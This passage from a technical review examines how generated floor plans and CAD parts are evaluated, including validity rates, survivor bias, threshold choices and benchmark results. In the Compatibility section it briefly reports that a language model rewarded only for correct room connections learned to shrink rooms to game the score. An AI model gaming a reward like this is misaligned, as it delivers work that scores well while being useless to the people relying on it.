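The formula may explain part of the difference between 3.75 and 9.58 per cent, but the test settings may also differ. The requests clearly affect the ratio too. When Qi and colleagues removed the units from their new descriptions and scaled all the dimensions to a standard range, the ratio fell from 30.16 to 15.85 per cent. Similarly, *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model from 2025, had a ratio of about 54.5 per cent on Text2CAD's descriptions and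 13 per cent on shorter ones written for the paper.

A low ratio can also come from the output format. *CADmium* (2025) attributes Text2CAD's low ratio to its specialised format, which steers the model towards valid outputs. But a solid that builds may not be the one the user wanted. Only 2.5 per cent of Text2CAD's outputs for the detailed descriptions from Mallis and colleagues met every tested requirement.

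The feasibility rates for bicycle frames also count only frames whose status was known. In the original dataset, some frames passed the written checks but did not build properly in the simulation software. The researchers discarded these as uncertain, although they thought most of them were invalid.

### Survivor bias

An output that fails to build has no shape to evaluate, so many papers calculate quality scores only from outputs that succeed. A generator that fails on most difficult requests is then scored mainly on the easy ones. Mallis and colleagues point out that when methods are compared this way, each is scored on a different subset of requests.

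Liu and colleagues calculated the scores both ways, and the ranking changed. They compared Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model prompted to reason step by step, with CadFusion, a model trained for this task. They had GPT-5 rate how well each part matched its description on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | CadFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs | 67% | 23.5% |
| Average score, valid outputs only | 5.18 | 4.90 |
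| Average score, all outputs | 3.05 | 4.22 |

Liu and colleagues included the failures by giving each one the 10th-percentile score for valid outputs, which was about 2 points for either model, judging by the averages. A failure should arguably score 0, since there is no part to judge. The averages would then be 1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.7 for CadFusion. CadFusion leads with either penalty, but the size of its lead differs.

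Scores computed only on valid outputs are still useful for comparing versions of a system that fail about equally often, and Liu and colleagues use them that way in some of their experiments. These scores become misleading when failure rates are as far apart as 67 and 23.5 per cent.

### Separate pass rates do not give the joint rate

Suppose that 100 floor plans undergo three checks, for overlaps, room connections and total area, and that 90 plans pass each check. The number that pass all three could be anywhere from 70 to 90. If the same 10 plans fail every check, 90 pass them all. If each check fails a different 10 plans, only 70 do. Independent failures would give 0.9³, or about 73. In general,

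max(0, 1 − Σ fᵢ) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ min pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the pass rate of check i and fᵢ = 1 − pᵢ is its failure rate. With ten checks that each pass 90 per cent of plans, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent.

The lower limit can occur in practice. Regenwetter and colleagues trained a GAN on a simple two-dimensional problem in which the points had to stay inside permitted regions. On average, its outputs met 91.7 per cent of the constraints, but only 83.3 per cent of the outputs met all of them. The share of failed outputs, 16.7 per cent, is twice the share of broken constraints, 8.3 per cent, as one would expect if there were two constraints and no output broke both.

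When outputs must meet many requirements, the average share of requirements met can be much higher than the share of outputs that meet them all. Mallis and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run its CAD code and correct any errors. Given detailed descriptions, it met 87.4 per cent of the requirements on average, but only 58 per cent of its parts passed every test. The second figure is the relevant one for an engineer who needs a part that is usable without further work. Readers cannot calculate it from the pass rates for individual requirements, so researchers need to publish either the share of outputs that pass every test or the results for each output.

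### What zero failures can show

If a generator has a true failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n outputs finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 (2.996). Liu and colleagues found no failures in 200 Text2CAD outputs, so the true failure rate for such requests could be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 150 failures in 10,000 uses. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 outputs without a failure.

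The rule assumes that the outputs are independent and that the test requests resemble those in actual use. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested a diffusion model that designs load-bearing structures. The model produced ten designs for each of 300 loading problems, and all 3,000 designs placed material where the load acts. If the ten designs for a problem tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 1 per cent than 0.1 per cent.

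### The size of a violation

A pass rate does not measure how large violations are, so it can hide progress. When the errors at the ten wall junctions fell from 2 mm to 1 mm, the pass rate did not show the improvement, but the average error would have.

The average size of violations does not show how many outputs fail. If one plan in ten has an overlap of 3 square metres and the others have none, the average is 0.3 square metres and the pass rate is 90 per cent. If all ten plans have an overlap of 0.3 square metres, the average is the same but the pass rate is zero.

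Regenwetter and colleagues reported both how many of the generated load-bearing structures had material floating free of the rest and how much of it there was. Floating material appeared in 6.6 per cent of the designs. It made up an average of 0.022 per cent of the pixels across all designs, or about a third of 1 per cent in the designs that had any. Such specks may be easy to remove, whereas a design with half its material floating free would need a new layout. Both kinds of design are infeasible as generated, and the amount of floating material only indicates how much repair they might need.

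### Thresholds and real examples

When a rule has no natural limit or needs a tolerance, someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice can determine which model ranks first. A limit chosen by a model's developers lacks the outside authority of a regulation or a manufacturer's tolerance, so the developers should publish it with the results. If the pass rate changes sharply between two reasonable limits, readers need the pass rate at both.

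Running the same checks on real examples helps show whether a threshold is sensible. Shao did this for room shapes, setting the limits from built apartments. Mallis and colleagues did it for tests written by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 13 working tests per part for loosely worded descriptions, and before refinement 9.4 per cent of these tests rejected the reference part. If the tests' errors were independent, fewer than a third of the reference parts would have passed all of their tests. Mallis and colleagues had the model revise its tests and discarded any that still rejected the reference.

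A real example may also fail a check because the example itself is faulty. People designed every frame in the bicycle dataset, but roughly 300 violate constraints, alongside the 4,000 valid ones. Someone has to inspect such cases to find out whether the check or the example is wrong. A check can also be so lenient that nearly everything passes, as with some tests for crystals in a later section. Real examples do not reveal that a check is too lenient, because they pass too. Mallis and colleagues therefore also ran their tests on deliberately spoiled parts, for instance with a hole moved or a dimension changed. The revised tests for detailed descriptions caught 79 per cent of the spoiled parts that had not been used in the revision, up from 64 per cent.

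## Where do generated floor plans fail?

A program can check many floor plan rules from the coordinates alone, which makes violations convenient to count. In November 2026, Shao counted violations in plans from four published generators and ran the same checks on built apartments to see how strict each check is.

### Four generators and two collections of built apartments

House-GAN (2020) and House-GAN++ (2021) are GANs that draw each room as a patch of pixels. HouseDiffusion (2023) and GSDiff (2025) are diffusion models. HouseDiffusion outputs the corners of each room, and GSDiff outputs a network of walls and junctions. All four work from a bubble diagram, which lists the rooms and the connections between them. Shao collected about 4,000 plans with five to eight rooms from each of the first three generators and 2,911 from GSDiff. Shao also used 4,000 plans of built apartments from RPLAN,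 a collection of about 80,000 apartments in Asia used in most research on floor-plan generators, and 14,324 from Modified Swiss Dwellings.

The checks come from the layout software of Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, the architecture firm that employs Shao. They run in a fixed order, and the program reports the first one that a plan fails. It begins by testing whether the rooms fill the apartment's outline without overlaps or gaps. It then calculates how compact each room is:

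compactness = 4πA/P²,

where A is the room's area and P its perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square 0.785 and a rectangle three times as long as it is wide 0.589. The next check concerns squareness, the short side of a room's bounding box divided by the long side. Finally, the program tests whether the walls of each room meet at right angles, because the firm's later checks need that.

Shao set each of the two shape limits so that 5 per cent of built apartments fail it. An apartment fails if any one of its rooms does, so a limit that failed 5 per cent of rooms would fail about 30 per cent of real apartments. That is the rate expected by chance for apartments with seven rooms that fail independently (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30).

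Each type of room has its own squareness limit. For RPLAN bedrooms it is 0.475, so a bedroom 4 m long must be at least 1.9 m wide. Such a limit can reject a real home. The narrow Swiss kitchen mentioned earlier measures 1.30 by 4.57 m, and its limit of 0.304 requires a width of 1.39 m at that length. Because the kitchen is 9 cm too narrow, the whole apartment fails, even though it passes the tests for overlaps, gaps and compactness and every other room meets its limit. The same kitchen would pass under the RPLAN kitchen limit of 0.275.

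### Overlaps, thin rooms and slanted walls

The four generators fail in different places. The table gives the share of each source's plans that stop at each check, in per cent:

| Source | Overlaps or gaps | Compactness | Proportions | Right angles | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPLAN (built) | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| Swiss apartments (built) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 70.3 |
| House-GAN | 11.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 48.7 |
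| House-GAN++ | 11.1 | 2.5 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 58.2 |
| HouseDiffusion | 70.4 | 21.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| GSDiff | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.0 |

The few remaining plans could not load or build.

HouseDiffusion has the clearest violations. In 62.7 per cent of its plans, two rooms overlap, and the median overlapping area is 1.35 square metres, more than four times that in the two-room example. HouseDiffusion's coordinates have no unit, so this area depends on Shao's assumption that the drawing frame is 18 m wide, as in RPLAN. Rounding cannot explain the overlaps, because the first test would still stop 67.5 per cent of the plans with a tolerance of 0.1 square metres. Without any rule against overlaps, it would stop 29.8 per cent. Shao counts these plans as "without a verdict" because the later checks cannot run on them, but an overlap of this size still breaks a hard constraint.

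House-GAN++ plans fail mostly on proportions. When Shao ran the proportion check alone on the plans without overlaps or gaps, 33.7 per cent of the House-GAN++ plans failed, compared with 5.0 per cent of RPLAN and 4.9 per cent of the Swiss apartments. In four out of five failing plans, only one room fails, so comparing all the rooms at once barely reveals the problem. By one such measure, the room shapes in House-GAN++ plans are only 1.4 times as far from those of the Swiss apartments as RPLAN's are, although House-GAN++ plans fail about seven times as often as the Swiss ones.

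GSDiff's low pass rate is a poor measure of the quality of its plans. The program cannot judge a plan with walls that are not at right angles, so it stops, as it does for a fifth of the Swiss apartments. A slanted wall is not a fault in itself. On the proportion check alone, only 6.9 per cent of GSDiff's plans fail, close to the rate for built apartments.

### The generator or its drawing format?

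House-GAN++ draws on a grid of 28 cm cells, while RPLAN's cells measure 7 cm, and the coarser grid could distort good rooms enough to make them fail the proportion check. To test this, Shao redrew the real RPLAN plans in the format of House-GAN++'s training images and ran the check again. Only 5.8 per cent failed. A generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would fail at the same rate, so most of House-GAN++'s 33.7 per cent failure rate must come from the model rather than the format. Other ways of coarsening the RPLAN plans barely changed the gap between real and generated plans.

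The same experiment shows that most of House-GAN's proportion failures come from the format of its training images, which replace each room with a bounding box and cut away any floor that two boxes share. When Shao redrew RPLAN this way, 34.2 per cent of the real plans failed the proportion check, compared with 32.5 per cent of House-GAN's plans. Only 2.0 per cent of the real plans failed when Shao left the boxes whole, so the cutting is responsible. On the compactness check, 10.2 per cent of the redrawn real plans failed, compared with 23.2 per cent of House-GAN's, so the format may explain only part of that problem.

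The two GANs also have identical rates of overlaps and gaps, 11.1 per cent. Both generators failed on only 46 of the same bubble diagrams, close to the 49 expected by chance, so the matching rates are not evidence that certain diagrams are impossible to draw. Shao had no comparable test for HouseDiffusion or GSDiff and does not determine why they failed, although the size of HouseDiffusion's overlaps suggests that the generator is the cause.

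### How much depends on the proportion check

The Swiss apartments pass the whole series of checks 12.1 percentage points more often than the House-GAN++ plans. Without the proportion check, House-GAN++ would lead by 13.2 points. It would also lead, by about 3 points, if each shape limit were set to fail 1 per cent of built plans instead of 5. There is good evidence that House-GAN++ draws unusually thin rooms, but a ranking of generators and real buildings by overall pass rate depends heavily on a limit that Shao had to choose.

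All these results are subject to Shao's warning that the shape checks test conventions, not validity. No expert reviewed the limits, and nobody tested whether architects or clients would reject the plans that fail. The firm's software is private, but Shao released a public version of the checker. The public version gave the same result as the private one on all 3,998 RPLAN plans in a test set that Shao had not used to correct it, including the same first failure for each rejected plan.

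### Compatibility

Papers on floor-plan generators usually report Compatibility, the graph edit distance between the requested bubble diagram and the finished plan. This score roughly counts connection mistakes and ignores the rooms' shapes.

Shao tested whether Compatibility, which counts the mistakes in a plan relative to its diagram, predicts which plans pass. In random pairs of one passing and one failing plan from the same model, the passing plan had the better score only 43 to 53 per cent of the time for House-GAN and House-GAN++, depending on which plans Shao included. That is about the same as chance. The House-GAN++ plans that failed on proportions averaged slightly fewer mistakes (3.87) than the plans that passed (4.09). Within each of the two diffusion models, plans with better scores did pass more often, but only 42 HouseDiffusion plans and 117 GSDiff plans passed.

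Compatibility still measures something a client wants, since a bedroom without a door to the hall is a serious mistake. But a model can easily exploit it. In an early experiment, Lara and colleagues rewarded their language model only for correct connections, and it learned to shrink the rooms until the connections came out right. This produced a nearly perfect Compatibility score but useless room sizes.

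### A language model that trained against overlaps

The final version of their reward, from May 2026, is the one mentioned earlier that gives nothing to plans with overlaps. Unreadable output also gets nothing, and any other plan gets the average of a connection score between 0 and 1 and an area score,

max(0, 1 − |A − A*|/A*),

where A is the plan's total area and A* is the requested one. For example, a plan with all the right connections and 76 square metres instead of 80 gets (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975. During training, the model draws four plans for each request, and the training program raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

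The reward reduced overlaps but did not eliminate them. The table shows the share of plans with any overlap, after a program had picked the candidate with the least overlap from ten:

| Rooms | Three examples in the prompt | After training on real plans | After training with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 12% | 3% |
| 6 | 54% | 14% | 5% |
| 7 | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| 8 | 51% | 37% | 13% |

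When the model generated one candidate per request, 26 per cent of the eight-room plans had overlapping rooms. Larger plans have more chances for mistakes, because eight rooms form 28 pairs that could overlap and five rooms form only 10. The test was also hard because Lara and colleagues left all plans with the tested number of rooms out of training.

Most of the overlaps are small. They take up less than half a per cent of the floor area on average, counting the 87 per cent of eight-room plans that have no overlap. Lara and colleagues do not give a separate average for the plans with an overlap, but it could be as high as 4 per cent of the floor, compared with 1.25 per cent in the two-room example.

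Volunteers rated the plans about as realistic as real ones. Lara and colleagues showed 40 people without design experience ten pairs of plans each. Each pair contained a real and a generated plan for the same eight-room bubble diagram. A vote for the generated plan counted +1, a vote for the real one −1 and a tie 0. The average was 0.028, so the generated plans won about 11 more of the 400 comparisons than they lost. In earlier work with other raters, HouseDiffusion scored −0.19 and House-GAN++ −0.52. The volunteers judged realism and did not measure rooms, so their ratings are compatible with overlaps in 13 per cent of the plans.

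Neither the volunteers nor the reward tested circulation, escape routes or the other requirements that Lara and colleagues list as unchecked. Shao could not add this model to the audit because Lara and colleagues released the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, but apparently no sample plans.

An algorithm that does not learn from examples can rule out overlaps. *DPLAN* (Lohani and Shekhawat, 2026) turns a list of required doors into a graph, then uses the graph to divide a rectangle into rooms that cannot overlap or leave gaps. But the resulting plans have no dimensions, and the method so far handles only rectangular plots.

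### General-purpose models in 2026

Lara and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, but neither consistently produced a readable plan. Newer models do better but still fail most of the time. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on the outlines of 2,000 real apartment buildings in North America. The models had to divide one floor of each building into flats, corridors and cores (the shafts that contain stairs and lifts).

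The geometric checks test whether the spaces stay inside the outline, avoid overlaps and cover the whole floor, each with a tolerance of 1 per cent. On a floor of 1,000 square metres, this tolerance allows 10 square metres to belong to no room at all, so it is far looser than Shao's. The functional checks require one to four cores, one to three corridors, correct labels and an area of at least 30 square metres for 95 per cent of the flats. These are the pass rates for a single attempt:

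| Model | Geometry | Function | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.4% | 46.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3% | 46.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 25.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 19.3% | 5.1% |
| FLOORA-0.6B | 79.5% | 84.8% | 78.1% |

The researchers' own model, FLOORA-0.6B, is tiny by comparison, with 0.6 billion parameters, but it had the advantage of training with a reward based on the same checks. Before that stage, it had only learned to imitate synthetic layouts, nearly all of which obeyed the rules. It then passed 90 per cent of the time on synthetic outlines but only 24 per cent on real ones.

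The commercial models were given only one example of the unusual text format, had to answer within 8,192 tokens and could not run a checker on their answers. The results therefore measure how often these models produce a correct layout in a single attempt. An architect who lets a model test and revise its work may see fewer failures. Newer models have also come out since the tests.

The checks are also incomplete. The prompt requires every flat to border a corridor and an outside wall, but the checker tests neither requirement. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues show layouts from the commercial models that pass every check but have poorly connected corridors or oddly shaped flats. The share of layouts that meet every requirement in the prompt must therefore be lower than the pass rates in the table, though nobody has measured by how much.

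### Plans drawn as pictures

Image generators can also produce floor plans, but only as pictures without coordinates. Çelik (2025), in *Evaluating daylight performance of AI-generated housing plans*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the specialist architecture tool LookX for plans of small houses in five cities with very different climates, from Jakarta to Tromsø. Only eight of the 31 plans were suitable for daylight simulation, five from ChatGPT and three from Copilot.

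Çelik excluded all of LookX's drawings because they had no recognisable windows and no clear room boundaries. For two cities, Copilot produced abstract shapes that Çelik could not read as floor plans. Çelik names these cities as Winnipeg and Tromsø, but the results include a Copilot plan for Winnipeg and none for Madrid. Copilot drew four versions for each request and Çelik kept at most one, so the 23 excluded plans were not all failures and do not show that image generators fail three times out of four.

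The pictures had no scale, so Çelik redrew the eight usable plans by hand and chose standard wall thicknesses, which makes the simulated houses partly Çelik's work. Some had far too little or too much light at noon. In ChatGPT's house for Winnipeg, the kitchen got 194 lux in winter, compared with a recommended minimum of 500. In Copilot's, the living room got 1,741 lux in summer, more than three times the recommended maximum. The living room in Tromsø got 9.6 lux on 21 December, but the sun does not rise there on that day, so no floor plan could have helped much.

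These results come from old tools. ChatGPT drew its plans with DALL·E 3, an image model from 2023, and newer image generators may draw clearer ones. The test by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues does not settle whether they do. It included an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but required it to write coordinates instead of drawing a picture.

### Checks against building codes

A building code would be a better authority than a convention, but few of its rules apply to a bare floor plan. Shao replaced the proportion check with one that does, the American minimum room width of 7 feet (2.13 m). The Swiss apartments' lead over House-GAN++ shrank from 12.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and among plans without overlaps or gaps, House-GAN++ led by 6.6 points. However, the Swiss architects had no reason to follow an American code, and House-GAN++'s grid is too coarse for this rule, since a room can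 be 1.97 or 2.25 m wide but nothing in between. When Shao moved the limit by one grid cell or changed the assumed scale by 5 per cent, the overall result ranged from a 4.8-point lead for House-GAN++ to an 8.7-point lead for the Swiss apartments.

Real apartments can fail code-based checks in large numbers. *GreenPlanner* (2025) applied an automatic evaluator to 71,125 RPLAN layouts, and only 26,600 (37 per cent) met its requirements for energy use and function. According to Shao, the evaluator learned from plans with labels for energy use and Chinese code rules. *GreenPlanner* treats the other 63 per cent as defective and replaces them with new layouts before training a generator, whereas Shao uses built plans to find out how strict a check is. Some of the apartments may really fall short, perhaps because they are older than the rules, but the evaluator may also be wrong, or the dataset may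 lack details that the real buildings have. If the apartments do fall short, a generator that imitates RPLAN perfectly will break the rules in 63 per cent of its plans.

Architects already use software to check detailed digital models of buildings against codes. The main bottleneck, according to *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026), is turning rules written for people into rules that a program can apply. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) describes a tool that helps with this by using a language model to write checking scripts. The researchers tried it on a house and the International Residential Code, and they warn that missing or outdated information in the building model can make the checks inaccurate. Generated floor plans contain much less information than these building models. The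 plans of Lara and colleagues, for example, consist of rooms and doors, so a program cannot test a rule about window size.

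## Does a CAD program that runs produce a part that fits?

In text-to-CAD, a language model turns a written description into a three-dimensional solid, usually by writing a short program that lists the modelling steps. For a chair leg with a tenon, a peg that slots into a socket in the seat, the program might draw a 40 by 40 mm square, stretch it into a bar 450 mm long, then draw a smaller rectangle on one end and stretch that by 25 mm to form the tenon. Many of these programs use CadQuery, a Python library.

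A geometry kernel, the part of CAD software that calculates shapes, then carries out the steps and determines which faces, edges and corners each one creates. If every step succeeds, the result is a solid that other CAD software can open.

The kernel cannot carry out every step. *CAD-WAM* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-CAD system that builds a part one step at a time, with checks before and after each step. Before a step runs, its outlines must be closed, its circles must have a positive radius, and a cut must have existing material to cut into. Afterwards, the result must contain at least one solid, and its volume must not have changed in the wrong direction, such as shrinking when material was added. None of these checks compares the part with the request, so a 400 mm leg would pass them all even if the customer had asked for 450 mm.

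### What counts as valid geometry

A solid is watertight if its surface has no gaps. It is manifold if exactly two faces meet at every edge. Two cubes that touch only along one edge break this rule because four faces meet there. Nobody could manufacture that connection, since it has no thickness. A part self-intersects where its surface passes through itself, as when a tube bends so sharply that its walls cross.

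Objects with several parts must meet two more requirements. Like the rooms of a floor plan, the parts must not overlap, and parts that slot together need clearance, a small gap that lets one slide into the other.

### Single parts

On simple parts, the best systems now almost always produce a solid. Li and colleagues tested several models on 7,962 single parts from DeepCAD, a public collection of CAD models. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, gave an invalid result for two parts (0.025 per cent). CAD-WAM, a much smaller model trained for this task, failed on 0.67 per cent. Other general-purpose models had higher rates of invalid output, at 9 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 28 per cent for Qwen3.8-Flash and 29 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

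The test was lenient in several ways. The parts take only about two steps on average, and each step stretches a flat outline into a solid. After every step, the general-purpose models received pictures and measurements of the part so far. If a later step failed, generation stopped, and the unfinished solid still counted as valid. In a stricter comparison of topology, which includes the number of holes through a part, about 4.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's parts differed from the reference.

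Invalid results are far more common for harder parts. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), by Wang, Meng and colleagues, sorts single parts by difficulty. Given descriptions of the finished shape, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, failed on 11 per cent of the simple parts, 20 per cent of the medium ones and 68 per cent of the complex ones. These are the failure rates after up to three retries with the error message. The complex parts need operations that DeepCAD's parts do not, such as a sweep, which moves an outline along a curved path, or a loft, which blends one outline into another.

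Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, failed on only 13 per cent of the complex parts, but its shapes matched the reference poorly, sharing on average only a fifth of the two solids' combined volume. Programs from the specialised system Text2CAD ran more reliably, failing on just 2 per cent of the complex parts, but their shapes were even further from the reference, with a shared volume of only 4 per cent.

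*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) measured how often a valid solid also meets the stated requirements. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, made one attempt at each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid. Only 432 of those solids (42 per cent, or 18 per cent of all attempts) had the right dimensions and features and passed basic manufacturing checks, such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm.

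A part can also be right at one size and wrong at others. Engineers expect to change a dimension in a CAD program and get a sensible new part. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a model designed a flange, a rim for bolting two components together. Changing the flange's radius also moved the circle of bolts and the base of a cone, which should have stayed in place. At the smallest radius, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, about three times the 1.15 in the reference design.

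### MUSE: objects with several parts

In *MUSE*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ask models to design complete objects, such as chairs, tables and business card holders. Most of the 106 designs have several parts, and the most common materials are wood and 3D-printed plastic. Each request describes the object's purpose, manufacturing method and permitted dimensions. It also lists the parts, the connections between them, the type of each joint and, where relevant, the clearance. Professional designers built the first designs, Claude Opus 4.7 created variants, and human experts reviewed the final specifications.

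Each model writes one CadQuery program per design, which then goes through five checks:

- Code: the program runs and exports a solid.
- Geometry: every part is watertight, manifold and free of self-intersections, and no two parts overlap.
- Structure: the right parts are present. A program identifies them by their relative positions, their dimensions and their number of faces.
- Interfaces: the right parts connect through the right type of joint. The program also measures the clearance in rectangular joints.
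- Function: an AI judge looks at drawings of the object and decides whether it could serve its purpose and would be stable.

The table shows the results for six commercial models. The columns for code, geometry and all checks give the percentage of designs that pass. The other three columns give scores out of 100, which fall when the model omits required items or adds wrong ones.

| Model | Code | Geometry | Parts | Connections | Joint types | All checks |
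|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 59.2 | 48.6 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.8 | 48.4 | 33.0 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.2 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 13.2 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

GPT-6 Astra wrote 106 programs, of which 105 ran, 95 produced valid geometry and 61 passed every check. GLM-5.1, the best model with openly available weights, passed every check on 16 designs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so on two.

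The typical geometric fault has changed from parts that overlap each other to single parts that intersect themselves. Of the 39 GPT-4o programs that ran, 25 produced designs that failed the overlap test, compared with only two of GPT-6 Astra's 105. All ten Astra programs that ran but produced invalid geometry failed the self-intersection test.

GPT-6 Astra's lead may be partly due to the test conditions. Dong and colleagues ran it through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran all the other models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Every model had a single pass at each design, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the model.

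The share of usable designs could be lower than 57.5 per cent. Nobody made or assembled any of the objects, and the function check uses drawings, which cannot show how much weight a chair will bear. The checks ignore the order of assembly, so a design can pass even if one part blocks another from being inserted. But the share could also be higher, because the program that identifies the parts rejects uncertain matches and may have failed some good designs with unusual proportions. Dong and colleagues do not state what score counts as a pass for parts and joints.

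### The clearance in one joint

The joint between the chair leg and the seat is a mortise and tenon, in which the tenon on the leg slides into a rectangular socket, the mortise. The clearance in one direction is the sum of the gaps on the two opposite sides, g₁ and g₂, or equivalently the difference between the two widths:

Δ = g₁ + g₂ = w_socket − w_tenon.

Suppose the specification asks for a clearance of 0.3 mm in both directions and permits anything from 0.2 to 0.5 mm. A model designs a tenon of 30 by 20 mm and a socket of 30.3 by 20 mm. In the longer direction, the tenon sits slightly off centre, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 mm:

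Δ₁ = 0.1 + 0.2 = 30.3 − 30 = 0.3 mm.

In the shorter direction there is no gap on either side:

Δ₂ = 0 + 0 = 20 − 20 = 0 mm.

The first clearance is exactly right, but the second violates the specification. A program can easily make this mistake by cutting the socket with the tenon's own outline. The geometry check would not catch it, because the leg and seat touch without overlapping and each is a valid solid.

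The mistake can keep a leg from fitting when somebody makes the chair. MUSE lists an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.10 mm for computer-controlled milling. If each width can be off by up to 0.1 mm, the real clearance in the shorter direction will lie between −0.2 and 0.2 mm. If errors in both directions are equally likely, the tenon will be too wide for the socket half the time. With the intended clearance of 0.3 mm, the real clearance would lie between 0.1 and 0.5 mm, and every leg would fit.

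MUSE summarises clearances as the average difference from the reference. For this joint, that is (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15 mm. Across all the joints the program could measure, GPT-6 Astra's average difference was 0.33 mm, more than the whole clearance in the example. Fit depends on each joint falling within its permitted range, but Dong and colleagues do not report how many did.

The average also has survivorship bias. MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest error in the test, 0.20 mm, but scored only 2.2 out of 100 on joint types. It produced few joints that the program could measure, and Dong and colleagues suspect that these were simpler. The program also ignores faces more than 3 mm apart, so the average excludes the loosest joints.

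### Why a shape score misses the fault

Like the narrow bolt hole discussed earlier, an error this small barely changes the Chamfer distance. For a chair 900 mm high with two socket walls each 0.15 mm out of place, the error adds at most 0.00006 to the score.

Random sampling affects the score much more than the missing clearance does. Li and colleagues pick 8,192 random points on each surface. For two identical chairs, the expected score is roughly 2,000 · A/(πn), where n is the number of points and A is the surface area divided by the square of the height. A chair with one square metre of surface would score about 0.1 against an exact copy, more than a thousand times the effect of the clearance. For comparison, the median scores of CAD-WAM and GPT-6 Astra on DeepCAD parts are both about 0.17.

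Counting features does not solve the problem either. At least half of the GPT-5.5 designs that Dong and colleagues could compare had no fewer holes than the reference, and the diameters were usually close. But some of the holes were too shallow for a screw or peg to go all the way in.

### Why assemblies fail more often

GPT-6 Astra gave an invalid result for 2 of 7,962 DeepCAD parts but failed at least one check on 45 of the 106 MUSE designs. Much of this difference comes from what each test counts as failure. About 10 per cent of its MUSE designs failed because the program did not run or the geometry was invalid. Another 32 per cent had valid geometry but failed on parts, joints or function, which the validity test for DeepCAD parts does not cover.

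The tasks also differ. On DeepCAD, the model saw the result of each step before choosing the next, whereas in MUSE it wrote the whole program in one pass. A MUSE design also has more places for errors, and the risks compound as they did for the wall junctions in a floor plan. If each of a chair's five parts and four joints independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole chair has only a 63 per cent chance.

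Single parts can be difficult for models, as assemblies are. In *Text2CAD-Bench*, where every design is a single part, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 11 to 68 per cent as the parts became more complex. How GPT-6 Astra would do on those complex parts is unknown, because Wang and colleagues tested older models.

### Parts that have to move

Hinges, sliders and gears must fit and allow the right movement. In a second test, Singh and colleagues gave the same eight models 120 pairs of finished parts. The models had to pick the faces or edges where the parts join, name the type of joint and give its position and direction. A simulation then checked whether the joint allowed the intended movement and blocked any other movement.

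With their first guess, the models found the right pair of faces or edges in 50 to 63 per cent of cases, also named the right type of joint in only 10 to 23 per cent, and got everything right in 7.5 to 15.8 per cent. Some of the failures may be valid joints, because the test accepts only the joint recorded in the original design, and two parts can sometimes join in another way.

The gap between producing a solid and producing a part that works is even wider for gears. *CAD-bench* (2026) sets 17 tasks, from a plain cube to a gearbox that turns rotation through a right angle. It tests both models that answer in one go and agents that can run and revise their CAD code. On the right-angle gearbox, 96.9 per cent of the agents' attempts produced a solid, but the average score on the full test, which simulates the turning gears, was 4.0 per cent.

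To validate the scoring, the benchmark's developers also ran it on deliberately faulty parts. All of these built successfully:

| Faulty part | Score |
|---|---|
| Rigid bar with axle holes instead of a pair of gears | 0% |
| Correct gears placed off their axles | 0% |
| Flange without its four bolt holes | 18% |
| Bolt and nut without threads | 41% |
| Flange with a bolt circle 1 mm too small | 80% |

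The scores give partial credit. The last flange scores 80 per cent, although its holes might not line up with those of the component it should be bolted to. The best agent's overall score of 68 per cent therefore does not mean that 68 per cent of its parts were usable.

### Parts that have to survive a fall

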